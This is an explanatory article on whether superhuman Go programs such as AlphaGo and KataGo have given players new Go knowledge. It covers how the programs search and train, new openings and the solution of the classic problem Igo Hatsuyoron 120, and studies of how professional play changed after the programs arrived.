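# Have superhuman Go programs produced new Go knowledge, and what does that say about learning from AI internals?

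## What is a superhuman Go program, and what would count as new Go knowledge?

Go is a two-player board game that began in China thousands of years ago. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board. In March 2016 it won a match against Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 international titles. "Superhuman" here means only that a program is stronger than any human. Such programs now run on an ordinary gaming computer. Players use them to check their games and have changed how they play as a result.

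Researchers also study the programs' neural networks, which are very large sets of learned numbers, to find out what those numbers encode. This body of work is smaller, and people disagree about whether it has taught players anything about Go. To judge that, a reader needs to know a few of the rules and understand fairly exactly how a program chooses its move.

### The game

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties, and stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group with shared liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board.

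An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. Most rule sets forbid players to capture their own stones, so an opponent can play inside an eye only if that stone completes a capture. A group with two eyes is safe for the rest of the game, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it can neither make two eyes nor escape. When two opposing groups hem each other in and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race. In simple cases, players can tell who will win by counting liberties.

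In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty and the group extends to gain a second, so the chase zigzags across the board. If the path is clear, the group reaches the edge and is captured. If a stone of its own colour stands in the path, the group usually escapes, so a stone in the far corner can decide whether it survives.

The ko rule, which forbids a player to recreate an earlier position, also makes distant parts of the board affect each other. It typically applies when one player captures a single stone and the other could immediately capture back, a cycle that could repeat forever. The second player must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat serious enough that the opponent has to answer it, and may then retake. Who wins the ko depends on who has more such threats on the rest of the board.

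The game ends when both players pass. Under area scoring, the Chinese method, players count their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Under territory scoring, the Japanese method, they count surrounded empty points plus captured stones. The two methods almost always agree on the winner, but filling one of the last neutral points between the two sides earns a point under area scoring and nothing under territory scoring. White receives compensation for moving second, called komi, which is currently 7.5 points under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. The half point prevents ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and puts handicap stones on the board before play begins.

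Players often use three Japanese words when they write about the programs. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner that players regard as fair to both sides. A sente move forces a reply, so the player keeps the initiative, while a gote move gives up the initiative. Near the end of a game, much of the skill lies in weighing the points a move gains against losing the initiative.

### How a program chooses a move

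Chess programs reached superhuman strength with evaluation rules that experts wrote by hand, but this approach failed in Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Go was too subtle for anyone to find good enough rules of thumb, so programs had to learn the knowledge instead. Most strong programs now follow the method named after AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

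It starts from a neural network with adjustable numbers, the weights, written θ. The network takes a board position s and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy **p** assigns every possible move a probability that roughly reflects how promising the move looks. The value v is a forecast of who will win. One could play Go with the policy alone by always choosing the move with the highest probability.

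The programs do better by searching. Starting from the position on the board, the program tries out a continuation move by move until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network once on that position, and carries the resulting value back up the line it came by. Then it starts again from the top. At each step it must decide which move to follow, and in KataGo, the program most players use today, it takes the move *a* with the highest

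$$Q(a) + 1.1\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, P(a) is the probability the policy gave it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N_total is the sum of those counts over all moves available in the position. In an invented example, after 100 tries, one move has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.4 and 60 tries, and it scores about 0.62. A second move has a lower average value, 0.50, and a lower probability, 0.3, but it has had only 9 tries, so it scores 0.83 and gets the next try. If further tries give poor results, its average falls, its count rises, and the search returns to the first move. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most tries.

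Training uses this same search as a teacher. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate forerunner. The weights start out random. The program plays whole games against itself, running 1,600 tries for every move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For each position it stores the share of tries that each move received, written **π**, and the eventual winner z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

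$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's move probabilities, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. Since the search usually picks better moves than the policy alone, a network that learns to imitate the search gets stronger. The stronger network then improves the search, so the next batch of games is better. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way in about three days, without using any human games.

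### From AlphaGo to KataGo

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo's policy network on moves by human experts, then refined it through self-play. The program judged positions using a separate value network and by playing them out quickly to the end. This version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a successor beat Lee Sedol five months later. In January 2017 another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

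AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It no longer used human games, hand-made descriptions of the position, a second network or quick play-outs (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaZero came two months later and simplified the program, with even fewer features specific to Go.

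DeepMind never released any of these programs, but its papers contained enough detail for several groups to rebuild them. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors in about two weeks. Leela Zero, an open-source project, spread its training across computers on the internet over several years.

David Wu, a programmer and amateur Go player, created KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) reports that it overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo still starts from random play and learns from no human games. Some of Wu's changes affect only training efficiency, but three affect what a player can read from the program's output or what a researcher can find inside it.

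Besides the winner, KataGo's network predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Wu added these estimates to speed up learning. If the program loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the error was, whereas a wrong ownership prediction locates it in that corner. For players, the estimates themselves turned out to matter at least as much as the faster learning. An interviewee in Lantz's *go lives* credits the score estimate with making KataGo more useful for study than any earlier program.

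The second change lets the network use information from the whole board at once. The layers of AlphaZero's network are convolutional, so the numbers at each point depend only on nearby points in the layer before, and information needs many layers to cross the board. Wu added layers that compute the average and maximum of a set of grids over the entire board and feed the results back to every point. His reasons, given in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, are that a ko in one corner depends on threats in another and that a player who is behind should take risks that a player who is ahead should avoid.

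Wu also restored some of the hand-made inputs that AlphaGo Zero had left out. KataGo's network receives 18 board-shaped grids of zeros and ones, and half of them hold facts that ordinary code computes beforehand: which stones have one, two or three liberties, which stones a ladder can capture, which move would catch the opponent in a ladder, and which areas are safe whatever happens. If researchers find a concept of "ladder" inside KataGo, part of it may therefore be the input passed through the network. AlphaGo Zero received only the stones and the recent moves, so it had to learn about ladders in training.

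### Outputs, internals and the search between them

When a player analyses a game with KataGo, the program's outputs include recommended moves, the predicted continuation, a win rate, a score estimate and a map of predicted ownership. The win rate is the estimated probability that a given side wins, and it can mislead. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) gives the example of a move that loses one point, which may shift the win rate by 5% early in the game and by 50% near the end. A program that maximises only the win rate also doesn't favour a ten-point win over a half-point one. AlphaGo was known for playing slack moves once it was ahead, which observers at first took for mistakes. The score estimate is steadier, and players already think in points.

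The internals are the network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Activations are arranged in board-shaped grids called channels, with one number for each of the 361 points. The largest network in the 2020 KataGo paper has 256 channels in each of its 20 blocks. A single layer of that width holds about 92,000 numbers for one position, with no labels to show what they represent.

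During each turn, the program searches by building a tree of possible continuations. This tree is neither in the weights, which stay fixed during play, nor on the board. Much of the program's playing strength comes from this search. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, using the same weights. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Without search, the program is slightly weaker than the one that beat Fan Hui.

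Egri-Nagy and Törmänen measured the contribution of search another way. They ran several KataGo networks on four games, with 100,000 tries per position, and counted how often the move ranked first after search had also been the policy's first choice. The two matched between 53% and 64% of the time, so in roughly two positions out of five, the move a player sees on the screen is not the one the network alone would have picked. They compare the policy to intuition and search to step-by-step reasoning, and call the comparison rough but useful.

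A researcher who reads the network perfectly might still not find the reason for a particular recommendation, if that reason is a refutation the search found twelve moves deep. But training pushes the policy towards the results of past searches, so whatever recurs often enough in those searches ends up in the weights in some form.

### Verdicts, principles and theories

"Go knowledge" can mean several things, and a program may supply one without the others. Questions about living and dead groups show the difference.

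The lowest grade of Go knowledge is a verdict on one position or move, such as that a white group lives even if Black plays first. A program's outputs are verdicts, in great numbers and of high quality. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, remark that the computer can simply "tell the truth" about a position that players used to argue over. They are right to put the phrase in quotation marks, because on the full board these verdicts are estimates. Exact solutions exist only for boards of up to 30 points. A perfect player would report only win rates of 0, 50 or 100%, so a reading of 70% partly measures the program's own uncertainty. A second search of the same position may even give a different move.

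A principle carries over to positions that nobody has examined yet. For example, players tell a real eye from a false one, which the opponent can break open, by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is false. A player can learn this rule in a minute, but it has exceptions, as principles in Go tend to. Some groups form a loop and live on two eyes that both look false. The old advice against invading a corner early at its 3-3 point was also a principle, and the programs overturned it.

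A theory explains why positions get the verdicts they do, and it gives verdicts on new positions without anyone trying out moves. The mathematician David Benson published a small one in 1976. His algorithm determines whether groups would survive even if the opponent could play any number of moves in a row, based on how the groups and the areas they enclose touch one another. It accounts for both the principle and its exception, the loop, which the rule of thumb gets wrong. In the simplest such loop, two groups share two eyes and each group touches both, so the opponent can't capture either group without filling both eyes. Mathematicians have built a far larger theory for the late endgame, which can give the exact value of a move.

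New knowledge, at any of these grades, has to be new to Go players. AlphaGo Zero discovered on its own several joseki that professionals already used. This was an achievement in machine learning, but players learned nothing new from it. Higher grades require stronger proof. A verdict only has to withstand strong opponents' attempts to refute it. A principle has to hold in positions other than the ones that suggested it, and someone has to be able to put it into words or at least teach it by example. A person who has learned a theory should be able to derive the answer without the program.

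## Which new moves and solutions did players get from the programs?

In April 2017, about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind published *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), an account of what the program had added to Go. It highlights a new way to invade a corner at its 3-3 point early in the game. DeepMind was promoting its program, and co-author Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, was by then advising the company. But readers can easily check the account, because it shows the old and new sequences stone by stone.

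### The early 3-3 invasion

Players name a point by a letter for its column, counted from the left, and a number for its row, counted from the bottom. Suppose White has a stone at D4 in the lower-left corner and most of the board is empty. Black invades at C3, diagonally below that stone. White blocks at D3 to keep Black from spreading along the bottom, and Black extends to C4. The two players then push a little further up the left side, with Black's stones nearer the edge than White's.

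In the textbook line, Black continues at D2, reaching under White's stones, and White blocks at E2. White threatens to cut off the D2 stone by playing C2, so Black connects there. White's stones at D3 and E2 touch only diagonally, and Black could cut them at E3, so White protects that point with F3. Black holds the corner securely, and White has a solid wall facing the rest of the board.

Players call such a wall's effect on the surrounding area influence. Early in the game the area in front of the wall is still open, so White can use the wall to support attacks and enclose territory. Players accepted the textbook line as a joseki for later in the game but had long thought it unsuitable for the opening, because a small corner seemed too little in return for giving White so much influence.

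AlphaGo left out the last four moves, D2, E2, C2 and F3. Two are Black's and two are White's, so neither player loses a turn by skipping them. White's wall then lacks the two stones that made it solid at the bottom, and Black has still taken the corner. Black's group is slightly less secure, but Black can either escape up the left side or play the omitted moves later. If White prevents one, Black does the other, which players call miai. Black can therefore play elsewhere on the board.

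The old objection applies to the last four moves, not to the invasion itself. The lesson is that an early invasion is playable if the invader doesn't help the opponent finish a wall. A player can put this into words, and it applies to any corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, so it counts as a principle. In April 2017 the support for it was thin: AlphaGo's own games and at least one professional who had tried the move in an official game. But the idea has lasted, and in a later forum thread titled *how has NN go engines changed way the top people play*, a strong amateur who posts as xela put new variations of the 3-3 invasion first among the changes in the opening.

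### Influence, move 37 and the Magic Sword

AlphaGo's other games don't fit the explanation that it simply values influence less than people do. In one game that Baker and Fan discuss, AlphaGo played Black and let White take three corners. It had little secure territory and relied on influence across the whole board. It even played an exchange that strengthened White's stones, because this also improved Black's prospects nearby. Players usually avoid such exchanges because they are certain to help the opponent and may gain nothing in return.

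In another game, AlphaGo gave influence away. According to a Go saying, playing on the fourth line from the edge brings influence, the third line territory, and the second only defeat. AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, which secured just four points and made White stronger. But the stones also kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo then reduced White's influence from the top and the bottom until it had a winning advantage.

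Baker and Fan conclude that the value of influence depends entirely on context. Few players would disagree, but the conclusion doesn't specify which contexts favour influence. They credit AlphaGo's value network, which takes the whole board as input, but knowing how the program was built doesn't help a player choose between the two plans. The games provide evaluations of particular positions, and nobody has yet derived a general rule from them.

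The most famous single move is AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, when AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally press from the fourth line against a stone on the third. Pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, which is usually considered far too much to give up. DeepMind's team reported that the policy network, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its search and value estimates outweighed that low probability, and it went on to win. Move 37 showed that a fifth-line shoulder hit can be good, but not in which other positions it works.

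AlphaGo also changed a joseki, or established corner sequence, in the notoriously complicated Magic Sword family. The usual result gives one player the corner and the other the side. AlphaGo, playing White, often gave up its access to the outside in return for territory. Most players would have rejected this because it leaves Black with a powerful wall, but White then plays as if the wall is worth less than it looks, and Black may even have to spend a move defending it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, played the line in a tournament and won. One win is little evidence that the sequence is good, but his willingness to play it shows that he took it seriously. This is again a judgment about one branch of one joseki, though Baker and Fan explain it by saying that a wall that needs reinforcement is a burden, which players could test in other positions.

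### Old judgements that survived

The same programs' moves also matched much of what players already believed. According to Baker and Fan, AlphaGo usually followed modern joseki. This is weak evidence that those joseki are good, because a program that starts by imitating people will play many of the same moves they do, whether or not those moves are good.

AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence, since it learned from no human games. After about three hours of training it focused on capturing stones, as most human beginners do. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports that it later arrived at the standard joseki that teachers show their students, then discovered several others, which it chose more often as it grew stronger. The standard joseki were therefore sound enough for a strong program to find independently. The program's other joseki were new to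 players, but AlphaGo Zero gave only the sequences, without reasons.

### AlphaGo Teach

In December 2017, DeepMind made the largest single release of such evaluations with AlphaGo Teach, a website where players could step through openings and compare moves. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) describes it as covering the 6,000 most popular opening sequences from 231,000 human games, together with the 75 games AlphaGo had played against people. Fan Hui, quoted in Yicai Global's *DeepMind unveils AlphaGo Teach to inspire players*, counted more than 20,000 joseki and 370,000 moves.

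At each position, the site showed the moves people had played, the move AlphaGo would play, and a percentage for each. According to a University of Alberta list of Go resources, the percentage is Black's estimated win rate after 10 million simulations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, so the site's estimates were based on an unusually large number of simulations.

The percentages were also hard to interpret. Sometimes AlphaGo's preferred move didn't have the best percentage. DeepMind explained that it had computed each percentage with a separate search, and that results vary slightly between searches. Players therefore couldn't treat small differences as meaningful. In a thread that lightvector (2017) opened as *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*, the amateur player Bill Spight asked what a 2% difference meant. The reply covered only how DeepMind had apparently obtained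 the numbers, by running the program for ten minutes per position instead of the one or two it had taken in its match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie. AlphaGo had no score estimate, so the site couldn't convert 2% into points.

John Fairbairn, a writer on Go history, inferred that most of the human moves in the AlphaGo Teach tool came from amateurs. In *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, he reports that he followed the first two recommended moves and found 11 human continuations listed, while a database of about 90,000 professional games gave a quite different selection. If he is right, a popular move that AlphaGo rated poorly wasn't necessarily one that professionals played.

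AlphaGo Teach gave players hundreds of thousands of evaluations but didn't explain why one move was better than another. It also had no evaluations for moves outside the published sequences. Players who wanted general principles had to work them out by comparing positions.

### A problem from 1713

Go problems, unlike most opening moves, have definite answers that a program could overturn. Around 1713 Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection of 183 problems for the school's best students. Problem 120 fills the whole board, with Black to play, and many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. The question is who wins, and by how many points, if neither side makes a mistake.

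The problem centres on a formation called a hanezeki. One player has a string of more than a dozen stones with a single liberty left, which the opponent would normally capture at once. Here the string is part of a larger capturing race, and capturing it at the wrong time loses that race. So both players leave it there and fight elsewhere, sometimes for dozens of moves. Every liberty they gain or lose changes when the capture becomes possible, so an early choice can affect the result 100 moves later.

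Three amateurs, Thomas Redecker and Joachim Meinhardt from Germany and Harry Fearnley from the United Kingdom, had worked on the problem for years. Redecker is ranked 1 kyu, just below the first master grade for amateurs. The three built on the work of a study group led by the Japanese professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and added several moves, including a clumsy-looking one they call the guzumi. By 2019, Black won by three points in their best line.

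Programs were no help at first. In a 2019 article for the trading firm Jane Street, Wu reported that every earlier program, including the ordinary KataGo, almost completely failed to understand the position. A hanezeki almost never occurs in the self-play games a network learns from, so the network evaluates a long string with one liberty as lost, as it would in a normal game. Search can't easily correct this error, because the consequences are too many moves ahead and depend on single liberties. In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Spight suspected a more general cause, that the programs can't count liberties in a race as people do. Groups that form a circle cause similar trouble.

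To fix this, Wu trained KataGo's strongest network for one more week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in problem 120, and the rest started from an empty board to preserve the network's skill in ordinary play. About a sixth of the problem games began at the original position. The others began at random points in variations that people had analysed or that KataGo had chosen early in the run. Wu didn't label the moves that people thought best. He also kept adjusting the komi to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that losing a single point could mean losing the game.

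During the week, KataGo's preferred line moved back and forth between known human variations, reaching the guzumi only in the last few days. By the end, it reproduced most of the surprising human moves, refuted a few side variations, and proposed three new moves in the main line. It estimated that with those moves White would win by one or two points. Wu was cautious about this result because in some lines KataGo's estimates were badly wrong until someone played the line out, and in others it needed tens of thousands of tries to settle on the right move.

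The human analysts could work out exactly what one of the new moves achieved. Redecker, who posts as Cassandra, explained in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2019) that White had two ways to finish the game in the old solution. White could let the large groups on both sides survive and lose by five points, or fight the main race to the end and lose by three, so White chose the race. At move 94 KataGo instead played D7, which threatens a single black stone and creates a spot where each side would like to capture a stone.

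- If White gets to capture there, White gains four points in the ending where the groups survive, and Black's lead in it falls from five points to one.
- If Black captures first, White uses the free turn to gain four points elsewhere, which again cuts the five-point lead to one. In the race, Black recovers two points by capturing an extra white stone, so the three-point lead also becomes one.

Either way Black wins by one point instead of three. White can't play the move earlier, and later it no longer has the same effect. KataGo supplied the move and its evaluation, and Redecker did the arithmetic without looking inside the network. He noted that professionals had not yet checked the analysis.

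The other new moves and much further work eventually turned Black's win into a loss. Along the way, Cassandra analysed a line in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* that ended in a draw. Karl Defontaines, an amateur who posts as Friday9i, then trained a larger KataGo network on the problem for 11 months, mostly on two consumer graphics cards. Defontaines writes in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* that he sent Redecker each improved version, Redecker looked for positions it misjudged, and those positions went into the next round of self-play. When the network had mastered them, Redecker looked for new weaknesses. In an edited podcast interview published by Go Magic, Wu says that for a time this combination of human and machine analysis was a little better than either alone.

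In February 2022 the group announced a main line of 205 moves that ends in a one-point win for White. Their website, Igo Hatsuyôron 120, gives the margin as two points if White holds a prisoner when the problem begins. This condition matters because one copy of the collection, since reprinted by a Japanese publisher, mentions a captured black stone that later copies leave out. The 2022 result holds under both Japanese and Chinese rules. KataGo had found the line in less than four months, and seven more months of training, including deliberate attempts to steer it towards other moves, didn't change the line.

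According to the website, the problem is "potentially" solved, but a crucial move may still be missing. Robert Jasiek, an amateur who writes on Go theory, applies a stricter standard. In *The most difficult problem ever. Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2024), a forum thread that continued into 2025, he asked whether the problem was still far from solved. Redecker asked what he meant by "solved" and pointed out that networks with quite different training had reached the same score. Jasiek answered that only a mathematical proof solves a problem, and that even the weakest kind must prove the score. The problem remains open by that standard. Redecker's evidence is substantial but not fully independent, since he used matches against Defontaines's network to find errors in his own network.

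Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) still gives White a two-point win with a komi of one, which matches the 2022 score if the komi stands for the prisoner. It adds variations that avoid the main capturing race and apparently reach the same score. Redecker's network was still finding new moves inside the known line in April 2026, according to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *News From the Main Semeai World* (2026). It tends to insert one forcing move that Defontaines's older network rates as clearly good for Black, probably because the older network has trained less on that variation. The new moves have not changed the score so far.

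No answer from the composer exists. The reprinted copy is marked only "Black first" and gives no result, though nearly every other problem in the book has one. Redecker believes that Inoue Dosetsu must have known principles governing the separate formations and how they interact, because so many variations depend on a single point. Fairbairn suspects that Dosetsu didn't know the outcome himself and composed the position as material for study. If such principles existed, KataGo hasn't recovered them. Players have a verdict on one position, reached through very deep analysis, and human explanations of why particular moves in it gain points.

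### Small boards

Go on a 7 by 7 board is short enough that people have tried to solve it since at least the 1990s. For a long time, most solutions had Black winning by nine points with perfect play under Japanese rules. In 2020, players using KataGo found an improvement for White, and KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) puts Black's margin at eight. The published variations show that White gains the extra point, although Wu credits it to Black in the podcast interview.

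White's key move is the 12th, a cut at D5 that looks pointless because Black can capture the stone. If Black does, a white stone at E6 becomes sente because it threatens to squeeze Black's stones together. Without the sacrifice, Black would capture the E6 stone. Black can resist by starting a larger fight, but most of those lines lead to the same eight points after complicated races and kos. The cut also justifies an early connecting move by White that most previous analysts had rejected.

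This improvement does not change the score under area scoring, where the last stone a player puts down is worth a point. White's new line loses by eight points under Japanese rules and by nine under area scoring, while the older lines lose by nine under both. That may be why earlier searchers missed it. In 2011 Chou and colleagues published the critical moves, which they had found with an older kind of search program. But they did not say who would play last, and their program made mistakes in the follow-up. It took another nine years for anyone to put the full solution together.

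Wu also had KataGo build opening books, which are large trees of positions with an evaluation of every move in them. At each position, the program ran a full search for its best move and added that move to the tree. It then searched again with the known moves banned, to make it examine alternatives a normal search would neglect. Wu also had it search deeply along lines that human analysts had claimed were optimal. He reports on KataGo's site for the books that the main 7 by 7 lines stayed the same while the tree grew fiftyfold, and that none of the extra analysis overturned a main line.

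This stability is good evidence, but not proof. A proof would need an answer to every possible reply, and the book omits an astronomical number of replies. For some positions, the program's win rates still leave the result uncertain. Wu thinks that most of the preferred lines, perhaps almost all, are optimal, and that a rigorous solution of the 7 by 7 board is probably beyond present computers. Even an exhaustive proof would be a verdict in the sense used here, because it would establish the result without giving a shorter explanation that applies to other positions.

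Some positions in the book do conflict with old principles. Teachers warn against the empty triangle, three stones bent around an empty point, because it gains few liberties for the number of stones used. KataGo's analysis contains positions where an empty triangle appears to be the best move. In one of them, it prepares a cleaner squeeze than the natural block. Players can learn from these exceptions, but nobody has turned them into a rule for recognising the next one. Not all the surprises were new. One odd diagonal move was in the earliest Japanese solutions, before 1990, but later analysts had forgotten it.

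Results for the 9 by 9 board, which people do play, are much less certain. Wu's first attempt in early 2023 disappointed him because KataGo kept refuting its own lines. He then spent about three months training a network for that size and used up to 500,000 tries at a time to build the book, against about 15,000 for the smaller board. The new network is far stronger on 9 by 9 than the ordinary one, but some win rates remain undecided as early as the second move. When Wu enlarged the book by about 70% in February 2026, some lines changed from a draw to a win or a loss, or the reverse, only several moves into the game. He describes the result as a compilation of a top program's opinions. Players can use it as a strong guide to openings, but its individual evaluations are less reliable than those in the 7 by 7 book.

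### The reasons players supplied

The programs gave moves and numbers but no explanations, so players had to work those out themselves. Some described a change in attitude more than a rule about how to play. Zhou Ruiyang, a Chinese professional and former world champion, told DeepMind that AlphaGo's play made professionals feel freer and that no move seemed impossible any more.

Xela, one of the amateurs in petri's thread, thinks a big factor is how well the programs respond to an attack. A human player's first instinct is to save the threatened stones, while the programs more readily give up part of a group in exchange for influence, or play elsewhere. This could explain why large frameworks have become less popular. If attacking an invader yields less than people assumed, the framework is worth less too. The reasoning is plausible, and players can apply it. But as xela says, players already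 knew about sacrifices and flexible shapes, and the shift had begun in the 1990s. On this account, the programs give players a better sense of how far to take a familiar idea.

Other proposed principles also have counterexamples. Xela also observes that KataGo plays forcing moves earlier than teachers used to recommend, but AlphaGo's 3-3 invasion succeeds because it leaves forcing moves out. Jasiek, who had studied the programs' openings for nine months, replies that the timing varies greatly with the position and can be early, late, or any time within a long period. He similarly objects to a lecture by the Go teacher Hwang In-seong, which he thinks wrongly tells players they can always ignore the opponent's last move and play elsewhere. Jasiek says the programs do this more often than people used to, but in many positions they show one correct move, which may well be a local reply.

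Jasiek himself goes further, considering perhaps 99% of traditional opening theory useless and the programs' play consistent by comparison. He adds, however, that the right choice can depend on the exact position and on deep reading, which makes the consistency hard to pass on to other players. He has clearly learned a lot and credits the study with improving his results, but he offers no comparably general theory to replace the one he rejects.

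A participant who posts as dust concludes that professionals may have learned to assess particular positions better without acquiring new concepts. Another, kvasir, partly agrees but thinks that many small lessons about shape could amount to a qualitative change, and notes that top professionals now choose more solid shapes than they did a few decades ago. Neither claims to know what professionals would say. Fairbairn compares the situation to Shin Fuseki, a new style of opening that became popular across Japan in the 1930s. Books about it sold more than 100,000 copies, but he says people are still unsure what professionals learned from it.

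## How much did human play improve, and did understanding improve with it?

Collectors have kept move-by-move records of professional games for decades, and a program stronger than any human can estimate how much each move in those games worsened the player's position. Researchers can therefore check whether players have improved without relying on what players believe. But a player can find better moves without knowing why they are better, so improved play isn't automatically evidence of improved understanding.

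### Seventy years of professional moves

The largest such study covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, had KataGo choose its own move in every position, then compared its win rate for that move with its win rate for the move the human played. They call the result the Decision Quality Index:

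$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{program}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

If KataGo gives its own move a 52% win rate and the player's move 49%, the player scores 97. A player who chooses KataGo's move scores 100. The researchers scored only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work suggested that players had learned most from the programs in that phase.

They then estimated the quality of play for each year, allowing for differences between players so that changes in who was playing wouldn't be mistaken for changes in quality. Quality hardly changed in the 66 years up to 2016. After 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and the first strong programs became public, it rose by about 0.6 percentage points per move.

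This small gain per move adds up over a game. In Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's example, a one-point mistake early in the game shifts the win rate by about 5%. At that rate, the gain is roughly an eighth of a point per move, or three to four points over a player's first 30 moves, which is about half of what White receives for moving second. The conversion is rough, but an improvement of that size would matter in games between professionals.

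Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from previous games. They found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection and subtracted that move's number from 60, so earlier departures score higher for novelty. A departure at move 10, for example, scores 50. Novelty rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, although the researchers had expected later years to score lower because the stock of recorded sequences keeps growing.

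These novel moves also improved more than other moves did. Before the programs arrived, they scored about 0.6 percentage points lower than other moves, after allowing for the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, so the difference almost disappeared.

The study's data only weakly support its title's suggestion that novelty helped cause the improvement. By this definition, each game has only one novel move among the 60 that the researchers scored. Novel moves improved more than other moves, but they account for only about 3% of the total improvement. The first novel move also affects every later position, so its full effect may be larger, but the index doesn't measure that. The researchers leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

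A separate team, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), found a similar overall gain in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which examined 749,190 moves from 24,973 games played between 2015 and 2019, an average of 30 per game. Before a superhuman program became public in 2017, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or just over 30%. Younger players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals more than stronger ones.

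In their analysis, players also made fewer moves that lowered their win rate by ten points or more, and the worst mistake in a game became smaller. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding large errors, which a player can do without any new theory of the game.

### Copying the judge

A high score in the first of these studies can come from learning or from copying. KataGo does the scoring, so a player who copied its moves would get a perfect score, and professionals now train with KataGo and similar programs. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used a nearly identical measure to detect cheating in a match where a professional had relied on a program.

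Players may have learned to choose moves that KataGo rates highly without playing better. KataGo is far stronger than any human, so when its evaluation of an ordinary opening move differs from a professional's, KataGo's is usually right. Random errors in its estimates also largely cancel out over millions of moves, but a consistent bias would not, and researchers have no independent standard for judging openings. Professional moves also show improvement when scored with Leela Zero, but it learned by much the same method and may share KataGo's biases.

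The other worry is that players have memorised the program's moves. In the first of several tests of this, Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had also improved. This rules out the simplest form of copying, in which players reproduce the program's first choices and otherwise play as before. But analysis software usually shows several good moves for a position, and a memorised second choice would still count among the remaining 60%.

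The researchers also found that move quality improved between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that never occurred before, and the researchers argue that nobody could have memorised the best move in so many new positions.

This test is weaker than it looks, because a new whole-board position can consist of familiar parts. Two players who combine known sequences in different corners may reach a board that nobody has seen and still play each corner from memory. Some joseki from the programs are also very long. In a 2026 game, the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo followed one for more than 50 moves without a mistake.

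A third test measured how well players responded when their opponent departed from KataGo's preferred move. These responses also improved, even though a player who had memorised only the best sequence would have no prepared answer at that point. Players can also study answers to common mistakes, so memory may still play some part. But opponents can go wrong in many ways, which makes this the most convincing of the three results.

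The researchers applied similar checks to novelty, which still rose when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had been played just before the programs arrived, so that human moves copied from those games would no longer count as novel. But those moves cover only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, and professionals could have studied many others.

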